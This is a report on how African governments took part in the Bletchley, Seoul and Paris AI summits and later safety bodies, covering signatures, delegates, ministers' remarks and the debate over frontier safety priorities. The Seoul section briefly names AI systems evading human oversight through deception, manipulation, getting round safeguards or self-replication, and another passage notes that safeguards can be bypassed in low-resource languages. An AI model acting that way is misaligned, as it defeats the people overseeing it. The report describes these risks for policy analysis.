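# African ministers at the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris AI summits and at Kigali in 2025

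## Bletchley Park, November 2023: Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda sign a declaration on frontier AI

Between November 2023 and April 2025, African governments took part in three international AI summits, at Bletchley Park in England, in Seoul and in Paris, and then held their own in Kigali, Rwanda. All four meetings touched on AI safety, meaning work to prevent serious harm from AI, including misuse, malfunction and loss of human control. Each produced at least one text that governments agreed to by name. Signing, attending and speaking about risk each need separate evidence, because a government can agree to a text without sending a minister, and a minister can attend without speaking about risk.

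Three African governments agreed to the declaration at Bletchley Park: Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda.

### Why the United Kingdom called the summit

The British government held the AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the estate where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the summit aimed to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, and about 150 people attended from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had given the reasoning for it in a speech on 26 October, arguing that better chips and more computing power were driving AI forward at unprecedented speed and that countries would have to deal with the risks if they wanted the benefits. Participants expected considerably more powerful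 models within a year and thought there was little time to act.

The countries defined frontier AI as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones available, along with narrower systems whose capabilities could cause harm. In late 2023 the most advanced models were GPT-4 and its equivalents, but that standard changes as the technology advances.

On the first day, the British government announced the next two hosts. South Korea would co-host a "mini virtual summit" within six months and France an in-person summit a year later, according to the UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023). Seoul followed in May 2024, Paris only in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026, with Geneva next. According to the Oxford Martin School's *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, hosts have been announced up to 2028, but the series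 still has informal governance, an ad hoc secretariat and agendas that each host sets. A government that agrees to one summit's text has therefore promised little about the next, where a new host may prioritise a different subject. The Kigali summit of 2025 was not part of this series.

### What signing meant

The Bletchley Declaration is not a treaty, and it provides for no ratification, penalties or body to check compliance. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the governments "affirm", "recognise", "welcome", "encourage" and "resolve". The text ends with a list under the words "The countries represented were" and has no block of signatures. British ministers and the African press nevertheless spoke of signing, which here means agreeing to appear on the list. Quenum (2023), in *Nigeria, Kenya, and Rwanda sign global declaration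 on AI risks and opportunities*, also called the text a "global convention", which makes it sound more binding than it is.

The declaration lists 28 countries and the European Union. This list differs slightly from the list of confirmed attendees that the British government published on the eve of the summit. New Zealand was a confirmed attendee but joined the declaration only on 23 October 2024, while Chile is on the declaration but missing from the attendee list. Neither list can therefore be used in place of the other, including for the African countries.

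Martha Bennett, an analyst at Forrester, said in ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* that the declaration would have no real impact on how governments regulate AI. She found more substance in the EU's AI Act, then still in preparation, in President Biden's executive order of 30 October and in the G7's principles and code of conduct. She had a strong case on regulation, but the declaration mattered more as a starting point. The later summits and a standing scientific report grew out of the meeting, and African governments referred back to it in their own declaration at Kigali in 2025.

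### What the three governments agreed to

The declaration begins with the benefits of AI for health, education, food security, clean energy and the climate. It then discusses systems already in daily use, in areas such as housing, employment and justice, and familiar concerns about their implications for human rights, fairness, transparency, bias and privacy, before addressing frontier AI.

The governments identified two sources of substantial risk from frontier AI: intentional misuse, and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning systems that do something other than what people intended and that people may struggle to correct. They wrote that both are hard to anticipate, partly because nobody fully understands what the models can do. They were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about frontier systems amplifying disinformation. They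 agreed that the most significant capabilities of these models carry the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda accepted this sentence, a strong one for any government, on the same terms as the United States and China.

The commitments that follow are softer. The governments set themselves an agenda in two parts:

- to identify AI safety risks of shared concern and build a scientific, evidence-based understanding of them, keeping it current as capabilities increase;
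- to build "respective risk-based policies", which may differ with national circumstances and which include more transparency from developers, evaluation metrics, tools for safety testing, and research and expertise in the public sector.

The signatories also resolved to support an "internationally inclusive" network of research on frontier AI safety. The declaration contains no budget, and the only date it mentions is 2024, when the signatories hoped to meet again.

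The three African signatories started from very different positions on the second half of this agenda. Rwanda had adopted a national AI policy in April 2023 and, according to Condia's *Nigeria, Kenya and Rwanda to ensure AI safety with ‘The Bletchley Declaration’*, had earmarked about $76.5 million for it over five years. Nigeria and Kenya had no national AI strategy. Kenya relied on existing law, chiefly its Data Protection Act of 2019. Two months before the summit, it had stopped Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that scans people's eyeballs, from recruiting new customers while the authorities looked into privacy and security. Kenya was regulating a present and fairly ordinary harm, far from the catastrophic risks in the declaration.

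The governments affirmed that developers of unusually powerful AI systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe, including by testing and evaluating them. None of the companies that joined the summit's session on testing was African. The declaration so places its heaviest duty on firms based outside Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, and it gives the three countries no new means of holding those firms to it.

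In a passage on developing countries, the governments noted the importance of inclusive AI and of bridging the digital divide, and welcomed policies that "could help developing countries strengthen AI capacity building" and address the development gap. The declaration does not fund such policies or make anyone responsible for them. The funding came in a separate announcement the same day.

### Who came

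The UK government's list of confirmed attendees, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), last updated on 31 October, includes Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda under governments. It gives the names of organisations but not of individuals. It includes two other African bodies, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which the British government filed under academia and civil society, and Rise Networks of Lagos, whose head, Toyosi Akerele-Ogunsiji, later published her notes on the summit. Akerele-Ogunsiji (2024), in *Of Guardrails, Sandboxes & Human Centred Artificial Intelligence*, defined AI safety as managing risks and vulnerabilities in the use of AI generally, a much wider field than frontier AI. The African Union is not among the multilateral organisations on the list, although the Council of Europe and the European Commission are.

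Photographs confirm that ministers from Nigeria and Rwanda attended. Condia published a picture of Bosun Tijani and Paula Ingabire with other delegates at the summit. Tijani is Nigeria's minister of communications, innovation and digital economy. According to the ITU's *Commissioner — H.E. Dr ‘Bosun Tijani*, he also co-founded and formerly ran Co-Creation Hub, a technology and innovation centre with a presence in Nigeria, Kenya, Rwanda and Namibia. Ingabire is Rwanda's minister of information and communication technology and innovation. Another photograph, in World Politics Review's *Daily Review*, shows the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, greeting Ingabire at Bletchley Park on 1 November.

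Kenya was also represented, but its delegate is harder to identify. On the day of the summit, a British government press release about development funding quoted Eliud Owalo, Kenya's cabinet secretary for information, communications and the digital economy. (It spelled his name "Owallo"; the US Department of Commerce's *Joint Statement on Harnessing Artificial Intelligence* has the usual form.) The quotation does not prove that he was there, because press offices gather such statements in writing beforehand and the release does not mention where any of the people it quotes were that day. No published source found for Kenya names its delegate or shows Owalo at Bletchley Park.

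### What the ministers said about risk

Tijani was the only African minister whose words the press reported as a speech at the summit. He called AI "a historical opportunity to create ubiquitous access to insights and intelligence" for global development. He then cautioned, according to Condia, that AI needs "safe ethical and inclusive development". Quenum gives a slightly longer version, which opens with the transformation brought by digital technologies.

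Tijani did express caution, but not much. In the words that reached the press, he did not mention misuse, loss of control, weapons or cyberattacks, and he listed "safe" alongside "ethical" and "inclusive" without distinguishing them. A listener could agree with the whole sentence while thinking only of biased software. He may have said more, since the press printed only an extract.

The other statements come from the UK government's press release on development funding, *UK unites with global partners to accelerate development using AI* (2023). Owalo came closest to the theme of the summit. He said the partnership would open up the benefits of AI, leave "the risks preparedness broadened" and ensure that developing countries "are not left behind in the AI revolution", but he did not specify which risks he meant. Ingabire said Africa had lagged in earlier technological revolutions because it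 lacked local production, and that the new money would help its countries become "producers, not just consumers". In his written statement, Tijani said policymakers had a duty to see that Nigeria "can participate and mainstream value creation from AI". Neither he nor Ingabire mentioned risk in the release.

The emphasis on production and participation looks like a choice. Although remarks about development are natural in a release about development money, Canada's minister François-Philippe Champagne spoke in the same release of using AI safely, and James Manyika of Google mentioned its "complexities and risks". The emphasis also fits a wider pattern. Aubra Anthony and Jane Munga, whose work World Politics Review summarised, found that the problem for most African policymakers, unlike their counterparts in the Global North, was more how to use AI responsibly to speed up national development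 than how to contain the risks of frontier models.

The published accounts do not quote Ingabire from the summit itself. Condia's article on the declaration quotes her describing Rwanda as a future home for "trustworthy AI technologies contextualized for the African continent", but she was talking about the national AI policy of April 2023. At a later AI summit, a moderator asked her whether the global compact on risk that he associated with Bletchley was possible at all. She said it was, but "it has to reflect the different contexts, cultural, linguistic, everything", according to Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale Cities Startups & Digital Sovereignty*.

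### Where African governments had no part

Eight roundtables filled the first day. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) lists their chairs as ministers from Canada, Singapore and the United Kingdom, the British government's chief scientific adviser, a researcher from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and three people from American universities and non-profit organisations. None represented an African government or institution.

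The chairs mattered because the British government agreed the published summaries with them, and those summaries are the main public account of the discussions. The group on misuse concluded that the latest models made it slightly easier for unsophisticated attackers to carry out cyberattacks or design biological and chemical weapons. The group on loss of control judged that current models posed no existential risk, but that there was too little evidence to rule out such a risk from future systems. It also raised the possibility of a pause in some frontier development. Other groups asked for action on the digital divide and cooperation to narrow global inequalities, and another called for geographical and linguistic inclusion in AI research.

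Some of this resembles what the African ministers said elsewhere, as does a passage in the Chair's Summary on developing countries that lack the technology to build AI "but will still be significantly impacted" by it. But the British government did not attribute any of these points to a country, and there is no way to tell whether Tijani, Ingabire or the Kenyan delegate made them.

On 2 November a smaller group discussed testing new models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, none of them African: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It also lists the European Union and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The leaders' declaration at Seoul in 2024 also had no African signatory, though Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda joined the ministers' statement there.

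The statement is more concrete than the declaration. Governments recognised that they had a growing role in making sure outside evaluators test frontier models developed in their countries, before and after release, for dangers to national security, public safety and society. They planned to invest in their own testing capacity and work towards shared methods. As its contribution, the United Kingdom announced its AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks.

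The testing statement mentions countries outside the group twice. The participants planned to share results, where they could do so safely, with countries where a model "will be deployed". They would also, "as appropriate", look to support the development of testing capabilities with partners in developing countries. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda could hope to receive results and support, but had no say in what the tests would cover. Brazil, India and China had also agreed to the declaration but were missing from the testing statement, so the omission was not aimed at Africa. Still, the governments that met on testing were mostly those of rich countries with close ties to each other and, in several cases, to the developers.

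### The AI for Development programme

The summit's most tangible offer to the continent was the funding announced on 1 November. The United Kingdom, Canada, the United States, the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation and partners in Africa put together £80 million (about $100 million) for AI projects, beginning in sub-Saharan Africa. Britain contributed £38 million of this through a programme called AI for Development. The Nigerian ministry publicised the partnership at home the next day, as TheCable's *ICYMI* reported.

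The British government set the programme these goals:

- unlocking the benefits of AI for the 700 million people who speak 46 African languages;
- making five or more African countries influential in the worldwide conversation on AI;
- creating or enlarging at least eight responsible AI laboratories at African universities;
- helping at least ten countries to write sound rules for "responsible, equitable and safe AI";
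- lowering the barriers that African innovators face.

Over five years, the partners would also fund postgraduate training and models built on African data with local skills and computing power. They planned to support research training and local datasets in Nigeria and to help scale innovations in Kenya.

The programme addresses safety in its goal on regulation and in a promise to help African countries "mitigate the risks of AI", but its goals do not include testing frontier models or studying loss of control. A university laboratory and a trained regulator would be useful for that work later, so the programme is compatible with the safety agenda. Still, the funding served the ministers' wish to produce and take part far more directly than it addressed the declaration's warning of catastrophic harm. The programme was still running in 2026, when IDRC's *AI for Development research partners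 appointed to the UN’s new expert panel* described it as a partnership between the British foreign office and IDRC, Canada's development research agency.

### Seats on the International AI Safety Report

The countries at the summit also backed a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, which became the *International AI Safety Report*. The British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it, and an advisory panel of nominees from the participating countries would comment on the work. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda have had seats on the panel from the beginning.

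| Publication | Kenya | Nigeria | Rwanda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | Mary Kerema (interim nominee) | Olubunmi Ajala | Crystal Rugege |
| First full report, January 2025 | Nusu Mwamanzi | Olubunmi Ajala | Crystal Rugege |
| British government's panel list, July 2025 | Mary Kerema | Olubunmi Ajala | Crystal Rugege |
| Second report, February 2026 | Country listed without a name | Country listed without a name | Country listed without a name |

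The names come from *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), and the panel list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*. Kenya's entry is puzzling because it changes from Kerema to Mwamanzi and then back to Kerema. The July 2025 list may be out of date. It contains at least one obvious error, since it describes the South Korean nominee as an adviser to Nigeria's minister.

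That description applies to Ajala, who advises Tijani's ministry on technical matters. Kerema and Mwamanzi are from the Kenyan ICT ministry, and Rugege runs Rwanda's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution. Brazil and Chile sent academics. Bayo Adekanmbi of Data Science Nigeria, who was not a government nominee, also served as a senior adviser on the interim report.

The panel helped to shape the scope of the interim report and gave feedback on the full draft. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the panel's contribution as "technical feedback only", and the writers had full discretion over the content. The panel does not endorse any policy. Its members' other task is to share and promote the findings in their own countries. In Kenya, Kimaiyo covered the 2026 edition alongside the country's own policy plans in *Kenya moves towards AI policy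 as new report shows growing capabilities*, written for the national newspaper *The Standard*.

The report's scope has meanwhile moved away from the ministers' concerns. The interim report had a section on the global AI divide and another on bias and underrepresentation. The 2026 edition is limited to "emerging risks" at the frontier and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, which the 2025 report had covered. It no longer has a section on the global divide either, though it notes that probably fewer than 10% of people use AI across much of Africa, against more than half in some countries. The narrower scope is closer to the frontier passage of the Bletchley Declaration, and it leaves the African nominees advising on a document with less in it about access and inclusion.

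A newer body, the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, now handles some of the wider questions. It began its term in February 2026 and has broader African representation. The countries named in IISD's *UN Secretary-General proposes experts to serve on scientific panel on AI* include Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, Egypt, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa and Uganda. Three of the panel's 40 experts are research partners of the AI for Development programme.

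## Seoul, May 2024: three African governments sign the ministers' text, and Kenya joins the safety institutes

The second summit was smaller than the one at Bletchley Park but produced more texts. South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted it jointly on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders met online on the first day and ministers met in Seoul on the second, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, an account from the Washington research institute CSIS. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda agreed only to the ministers' text.

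### Four texts from one summit

| Text | Date | Who agreed to it | African governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration | 21 May | Leaders of ten countries and the EU | None |
| Seoul Statement of Intent on AI safety science (annex to the Declaration) | 21 May | The same leaders | None |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 21 May | 16 companies | None; no government signed |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May | Ministers of 27 countries and the EU | Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda |

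The ten countries in the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) are the same ten that had agreed the safety-testing statement at Bletchley Park. The Australian government published the leaders' texts as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), which could be misread as meaning that every country at the summit had signed. The ten countries' leaders recognised that the benefits and risks of AI will affect all states, and undertook to include "a wide range of international stakeholders" in conversations about governing it, but made no more specific offer to countries outside the group.

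The annex, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), mattered more for Kenya in the end. In it, the leaders discussed sharing information about models' capabilities and risks, monitoring AI harms and incidents, and building evaluations together. They also said they aimed to create an international network for this work.

Separately, the 16 firms promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would measure the risks of their frontier models, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul*. The release locates the firms in the United States, China, the Middle East and Europe, among other places, and does not mention Africa.

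### What the ministers agreed to

At Bletchley Park, governments had accepted that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers began to spell out what would count as a severe risk. They named two kinds of capability:

- meaningful help to non-state actors in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons;
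- the ability or tendency to evade human oversight, whether by getting round safeguards, by manipulation and deception, or by replicating and adapting without human approval.

The ministers planned to identify thresholds at which the risk from a model would be severe if nobody took suitable measures against it, but they set none in Seoul. The factors they listed included a model's capabilities, limitations and propensities, how well its safeguards withstand attack, its foreseeable misuses, and the wider system in which people use it. They would do this work with companies, universities and civil society, with the "ambition" of having proposals ready before the next summit, in France. The British government said that countries had never before agreed to develop shared thresholds of this kind.

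The duties also fall unevenly. Ministers recognised a role in setting frameworks for frontier models commercially or publicly available in their countries, which applies equally to Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. Their "increasing role" in promoting outside evaluations, as in the Bletchley testing statement, covers only models developed in their own countries, so it falls mainly on the governments that host the leading firms. The text again gave the three African governments no right to inspect a model.

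One paragraph under safety comes closer to the concerns African ministers voiced in 2023. Governments planned to share good practice and evaluation datasets through their AI safety institutes "or other relevant institutions", and to write testing guidelines together. They added that testing methods need to account for cultural and linguistic diversity. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may not refuse it in Hausa or Kinyarwanda, and a tester who works only in English would miss this.

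The other two parts of the statement deal with access. Under innovation, ministers committed to making AI resources easier for small firms, start-ups and universities to obtain, and encouraged low-power chips and efficient data centres. Under inclusivity, they promised AI education and digital literacy, and saw a need for more joint research and training with developing countries. They also wanted developing countries to take part in joint efforts towards the UN's development goals, but the statement, like the Bletchley declaration, has no budget.

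### Who represented the three governments

Rwanda took part in the ministers' sessions. For Kenya and Nigeria there is no evidence that anyone did.

Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications lists 19 governments as "main participants" in *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), and Rwanda is the only African one. Kenya and Nigeria appear further down the same page, among the countries that adopted the ministers' statement. The hosts' own participants list, in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), has the same 19 governments plus Italy and also omits Kenya and Nigeria.

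These lists do not prove that the two countries were absent. "Main participants" implies a selection, and the Japanese ministry may have worked from the hosts' list, in which case the two sources would not be independent. The hosts also expected more countries than either list contains. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) programme refers to representatives from 30 countries involved in the *International AI Safety Report*, a group that included Kenya and Nigeria.

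However, a country could join a Seoul text without attending. Eight of the 27 signatories are missing from the British list, including Mexico, the Netherlands and New Zealand. For the leaders' session, Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs noted that Australia was taking part "only in the outcome document". China attended the ministers' sessions but did not join their statement. Kenya and Nigeria probably agreed to the text from a distance, even though it opens with the words "We, the Ministers of" and refers to the discussion in the room.

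Neither list names individuals. No published source found for this report identifies Rwanda's delegate or quotes a Kenyan, Nigerian or Rwandan representative on risk at the summit. The closing British press release quotes only the two hosts' ministers, and the Japanese account summarises only the Japanese vice-minister's remarks.

Kenya did send a senior official to a different meeting in Seoul two months earlier, which is easy to confuse with this one. Ranjan (2024) reported in *Kenya Champions Ethical AI Use at International Conference in Seoul* that John Tanui, the top civil servant in the ICT ministry, stood in for his minister, Owalo, at a conference on AI, digital technologies and democracy. Tanui spoke about the ethical use of AI, fundamental freedoms and democratic values.

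### Kenya joins the network of safety institutes

Kenya became a founding member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, although it had not signed the leaders' Statement of Intent that led to the network. Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, launched the network at the Seoul summit. Germany and Italy were potential members because they had signed the statement. In September 2024 Raimondo and Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, confirmed Kenya as the final member instead, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) notes that Germany and Italy would take part only through the European Union.

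The network first met in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, represented the country. He is an ambassador, not a minister. Kenya was the only African member, alongside Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*.

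The network is a forum for technical work and does not regulate anyone. At the launch, its members discussed how to manage the risks of synthetic content (AI-generated text, images, audio and video), test foundation models and assess the risks of advanced systems. They agreed on principles for risk assessment, including transparency and reproducibility, so that a second team could repeat a test and compare results.

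Thigo's remarks at the launch were more about cooperation than particular dangers. He told KBC's audience that the safe use of AI "requires a strong international ecosystem" and that the network would help avoid "fragmented governance that could hold back innovation". Mabonga reported in *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya's Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch* that Thigo spoke in the plenary of making "the benefits of innovation" accessible to all nations. He did not mention weapons or loss of control in these extracts, though both were in the statement his government had joined in May.

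In December 2025 the network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) noted that the new name drops the word "safety". Britain's AI Security Institute, which now coordinates the network, described the change as a new focus on the science of evaluation. The network has since published a list of key practices and open questions for automated tests of AI models. *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, from the US standards agency NIST, still lists Kenya among the ten members. The membership lists do not show how much of the testing Kenya does.

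Kenya appears to have no AI safety institute of its own. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) describes the founding members as "AI safety institutes and government mandated offices", which could include an office in a country without an institute. *Towards an African Agenda for AI Safety*, a 2025 policy paper, found that no African country had a dedicated institute. It listed five states with meaningful activity on AI safety: Ghana, Kenya, Morocco, Rwanda and South Africa. The list did not include Nigeria, which had signed at both Bletchley Park and Seoul. No published source found for this report shows that Kenya has opened an institute since.

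### Kenya's safety initiative in 2026

In an August 2026 interview, Thigo named three concerns for Kenya: loss of human agency, child safety and exclusion. He described the first as people letting machines think for them, which differs from the Seoul ministers' worry about systems that escape oversight. "We are basically outsourcing our lives and our brains to these machines," he said, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), and he called this the number one risk. On child safety, he wanted families to understand the technology and did not want to ban it. His concern about exclusion was that AI moves so fast that most people could miss its opportunities. He also argued for shared computing infrastructure, because smallholder farming and other low-income sectors cannot afford their own.

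On 17 September, Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026) reported that, according to Thigo, Kenya was working with countries including Australia and the United Kingdom on a declaration to advance cooperation on AI safety, with a particular focus on protecting children. Thigo said the subject had gained momentum after President William Ruto and President Emmanuel Macron of France held a session on it at a summit in Nairobi. Kenya had already joined a G7 call for safer digital spaces for minors (Tongola, *G7, Kenya, and partners call for safer digital spaces for minors*, 2026). The September report included no draft, signing date or full list of countries, so it is evidence only of an intention.

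Kenya did sign a declaration five days later, with Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. Abraham Korir Sing'Oei, principal secretary of Kenya's foreign ministry, and Elizabeth Kelly of Anthropic signed the framework for cooperation in New York on 22 September, and Thigo witnessed it. According to Capital FM's *Kenya, Anthropic sign framework for responsible AI cooperation* (2026), it covers "AI safety and evaluation" along with skills, research, public services, education and health. Ministries still have to design the programmes. Thigo's comments were about local expertise and control over Kenyan data. If the evaluation work goes ahead, it could give Kenyan researchers contact with a frontier developer, which the summit texts never secured, but the developer would have to accept the terms.

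### Should frontier safety be a priority for African governments?

Thigo's concerns overlap only partly with what Kenya signed in Seoul, and African researchers disagree about whether that is a problem. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, collected several of their views in a project on AI safety and the "global majority", a term for Africa, Asia, Latin America and other regions outside the rich West.

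Grace Chege, a scholar at the ILINA Program, an AI safety research group, argued in Brookings' *Is open-access AI the great safety equalizer for African countries* that African countries "cannot ignore AI safety" because they are particularly vulnerable to harm from AI, and more so as its capabilities grow. At a webinar in February 2025, she defined AI safety as preventing harm to society from frontier systems, and included present risks that could grow with the technology. On this view, a government's work on current problems such as deepfakes also prepares it for more capable models, and the reverse. Brookings' *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* presents spending on safety as a support for long-term development.

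The strongest objection is about who decides what counts as safety. Chinasa Okolo of Brookings opened the same webinar, Brookings' *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025), by criticising accounts of AI safety that favour Western perspectives and technical risk and neglect broader social harms. Tech Policy Press' *Why the global AI safety agenda cannot see African harms* describes the result at an international dialogue on AI, where scientists warned that frontier models could deceive people, while most governments of the Global South argued about power and capacity. A South African delegate demanded frameworks that reflect the realities of developing countries. If a small group of states and companies writes the standards, an African government that adopts their priorities may assign scarce staff to risks it cannot influence and miss the harms its own citizens report.

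Chege's own evidence partly supports this objection. She told the webinar that African safety researchers lack compute (the chips and data centres that AI needs), reliable electricity, internet access and funding. They also depend on companies in the Global North, which alone decide what to release and to whom. An African copy of the British institute would face all of these problems from the start.

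But the objection is a stronger argument against building such a copy than against taking part in testing. Foreign models reach African users whether or not African governments study them, and testers elsewhere are poorly placed to find failures in African languages. At the webinar, Jam Kraprayoon made a similar point about Southeast Asia, saying that developers need to adapt safeguards to local conditions because people may get round them in languages with little training data. Kenya can use its seat in the network to press for this with fairly few resources, and doing so does not stop Thigo from putting children first at home.

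Several proposals would spread the cost across the continent. In Brookings' *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, Joanna Wiaterek, Cecil Abungu and Okolo recommended a permanent regional task force on AI safety and security. *Towards an African Agenda for AI Safety* calls for an African institute, a yearly African Union forum, and early warning systems with benchmarks in at least 25 African languages. Eswatini has started on a smaller scale, with a standards centre launched in October 2026. According to Omelo in *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre*, the centre is meant to make African businesses less dependent on outside assessments.

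## Paris, February 2025: more African signatories and less about severe risk

In Seoul, ministers had hoped to have proposals on thresholds for severe risk ready for the next summit, in France. That summit opened on 10 February 2025. France and India, the co-chairs, called it the AI Action Summit, and safety was no longer its main subject. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists its five themes as public service AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. The *International AI Safety Report*, published twelve days before the summit opened, came under the theme of trust in AI.

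Seven African governments signed the closing statement, compared with three at Bletchley Park and three in Seoul. The African Union Commission, the AU's executive body, also signed.

### The African signatories

The Élysée's official French text, *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), lists 58 countries, the European Union and the AU Commission. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the same 60 names in English.

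| African signatory | Signed at Bletchley Park and Seoul? | Representative known to have been in Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Djibouti | No | None identified |
| Kenya | Yes, both | William Kabogo, ICT minister; Philip Thigo, technology envoy |
| Morocco | No | Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni, digital minister |
| Nigeria | Yes, both | Bosun Tijani, digital minister |
| Rwanda | Yes, both | Paula Ingabire, ICT minister |
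| Senegal | No | Present, but no name given |
| South Africa | No | None identified |
| African Union Commission | No | Amani Abou-Zeid, commissioner for infrastructure and energy |

Other counts of the signatories differ. An earlier copy, the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), has 73 entries because it includes organisations such as UNESCO and the software company Hugging Face. It also lists Estonia twice and leaves out Cambodia. Two days after the summit, Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025) put the number of countries at 61, without naming them. Late signatures could explain the higher figure, since the Élysée had said that more countries might still sign, according to Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed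 Paris AI summit declaration* (2025). The African names are the same on both full lists.

Some copies of the statement have a footnote that names Benin, Botswana, Burundi and other countries as "members", not as signatories. They are probably members of the Paris Pact for People and the Planet, an initiative on development and climate finance that the statement cites in its first paragraph.

### Who came

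The evidence on attendance is much better than for Seoul. Kabogo and Thigo headed the Kenyan delegation, according to TechTrendsKE's *CS Kabogo, Amb. Thigo Lead Kenyan Delegation as France AI Summit Begins*. Tijani joined the plenary of heads of state and government on 11 February, according to *#WeekInReview* (2025) from Nigeria's Federal Ministry of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy. *#WeekInReview* also reports that President Bola Tinubu met Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that week, but does not mention Tinubu attending the plenary.

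Ingabire spoke on a panel on 10 February with ministers from Nigeria, Togo and Ghana, according to The New Times' *ICT minister on how Rwanda uses AI in healthcare, agriculture* (2025). El Fallah Seghrouchni led Morocco's delegation, according to the Moroccan news agency MAP's *Morocco Joins AI Action Summit, Backs $400 Million Initiative* (2025). Abou-Zeid, who was about to leave office, represented the AU Commission, according to the African Union's *Africa at the Forefront of AI Revolution* (2025).

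There is little published evidence of who represented the other three signatories. *The AI Action Summit 2025* (2025), by the consultancy Dalberg, counts Senegal among the countries whose leaders attended, but does not specify whether that meant Alioune Sall, the digital minister. None of the published sources found names a delegate from Djibouti or places South Africa's communications minister, Solly Malatsi, at the summit. TechTrendsKE lists South Africa and Senegal, along with Kenya, Mauritania and Togo, as taking part in the working groups and steering committees that helped prepare the summit.

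Several African ministers came from countries that did not sign. Besides the ministers from Togo and Ghana, Tijani's diary mentions Honorato Evita Oma of Equatorial Guinea, who joined him on a panel about a unified African approach to AI. The Council of Europe's *African engagement in global AI governance* (2025), the agenda of a side event, lists Amr Talaat of Egypt and Stephanie Delmotte of Madagascar as speakers, though they may not have attended.

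That side event was about a firmer commitment. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, wanted African countries to join its Framework Convention on AI, the first international treaty on the subject. No African government had helped negotiate the treaty.

### What the statement keeps, drops and adds

The signatories affirmed six priorities:

- making AI more accessible, to reduce digital divides;
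- ensuring that AI is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy";
- encouraging innovation and avoiding concentration of the market;
- using AI in ways that are good for work and labour markets;
- making AI sustainable for people and the planet;
- strengthening international cooperation on governance.

"Safe" is one of seven adjectives in the second priority. The signatories also gave safety its own short paragraph, where they agreed that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety". They commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep working on transparency and on risks to "information integrity", which covers disinformation.

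The Paris statement does not mention the danger of catastrophic harm, which governments had accepted in 2023. It also omits chemical and biological weapons, systems that evade human oversight, and outside testing of models. It contains no thresholds for severe risk and sets no new date for them. Governments that signed in Paris did not withdraw from the earlier texts, and Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda remain signatories to both. But Djibouti, Morocco, Senegal and South Africa joined only in Paris, so they have never accepted the language on catastrophic harm at these summits.

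Much of the new material in the statement is about energy and work. This was the first of these summits where governments discussed AI and energy, and they welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use at the International Energy Agency. They also saw a need for a network of observatories to study how AI changes jobs, training and working conditions.

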